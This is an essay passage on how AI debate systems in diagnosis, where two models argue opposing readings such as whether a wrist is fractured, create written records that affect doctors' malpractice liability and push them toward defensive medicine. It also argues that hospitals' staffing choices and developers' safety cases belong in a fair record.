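Suppose one model argues that a patient's wrist is fractured and another argues that it isn't. If the doctor sides with the second and the wrist turns out to be broken, the patient's lawyer has a detailed written argument for the diagnosis the doctor rejected. When a debate covers the only two possible answers, one side always argues for the right one, so every mistake by the doctor leaves a written argument against it.

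A record of a rejected warning can make a doctor's decision look worse than it was. Suppose a doctor rejects an AI system's argument for a fracture in 900 patients and is right about 890 of them. Those 890 records also contain rejected warnings, but no lawyer will have reason to read them. A jury sees one of the other ten, knows how it ended, and may find the warning much more convincing than it would have seemed when the doctor made the decision.

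The doctor's written reply could matter more than the models' arguments. "Pressed below the thumb, no pain, repeat X-ray in ten days" shows that the doctor took the possibility seriously and had a reason for the decision. Courts in malpractice cases generally consider whether the doctor met the standard of care, not just whether the diagnosis was right, so a note like this could be a strong defence. A log showing that the doctor closed two 189-word arguments after four seconds could be very damaging.

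In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) point out that doctors' notes can become evidence in a malpractice suit. They want designers to help doctors understand which information from an AI system could be used for or against them. They also report that fear of lawsuits leads doctors to order more tests and refer more patients, apparently without improving care. A debate could make this worse by producing a written warning about every patient. The legally safest course for the doctor would then be to order a scan whenever either model mentions a danger, and the hospital would lose much of the benefit of having a person decide.

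Hospitals could reduce this risk by keeping the debates short and asking the doctor to answer the strongest objection in one line. Courts would also need to see how often doctors rightly reject similar objections. Otherwise, a record meant to show how the doctor reasoned will mostly show that the doctor turned out to be wrong.

A fair record must also cover the people who designed the doctor's job. It should state how many patients the doctor had that day, how much time the hospital allowed for each, which version of the software was running and what the hospital knew about its errors. In Tempe, a camera in the car recorded where the operator was looking, but only a federal investigation revealed the company's decisions about braking and staffing. The nearest equivalent for developers is the safety case, which Ryan and colleagues say can show in court that engineers took reasonable care.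 It can also show which risks the engineers knew about and left for the doctor to catch.
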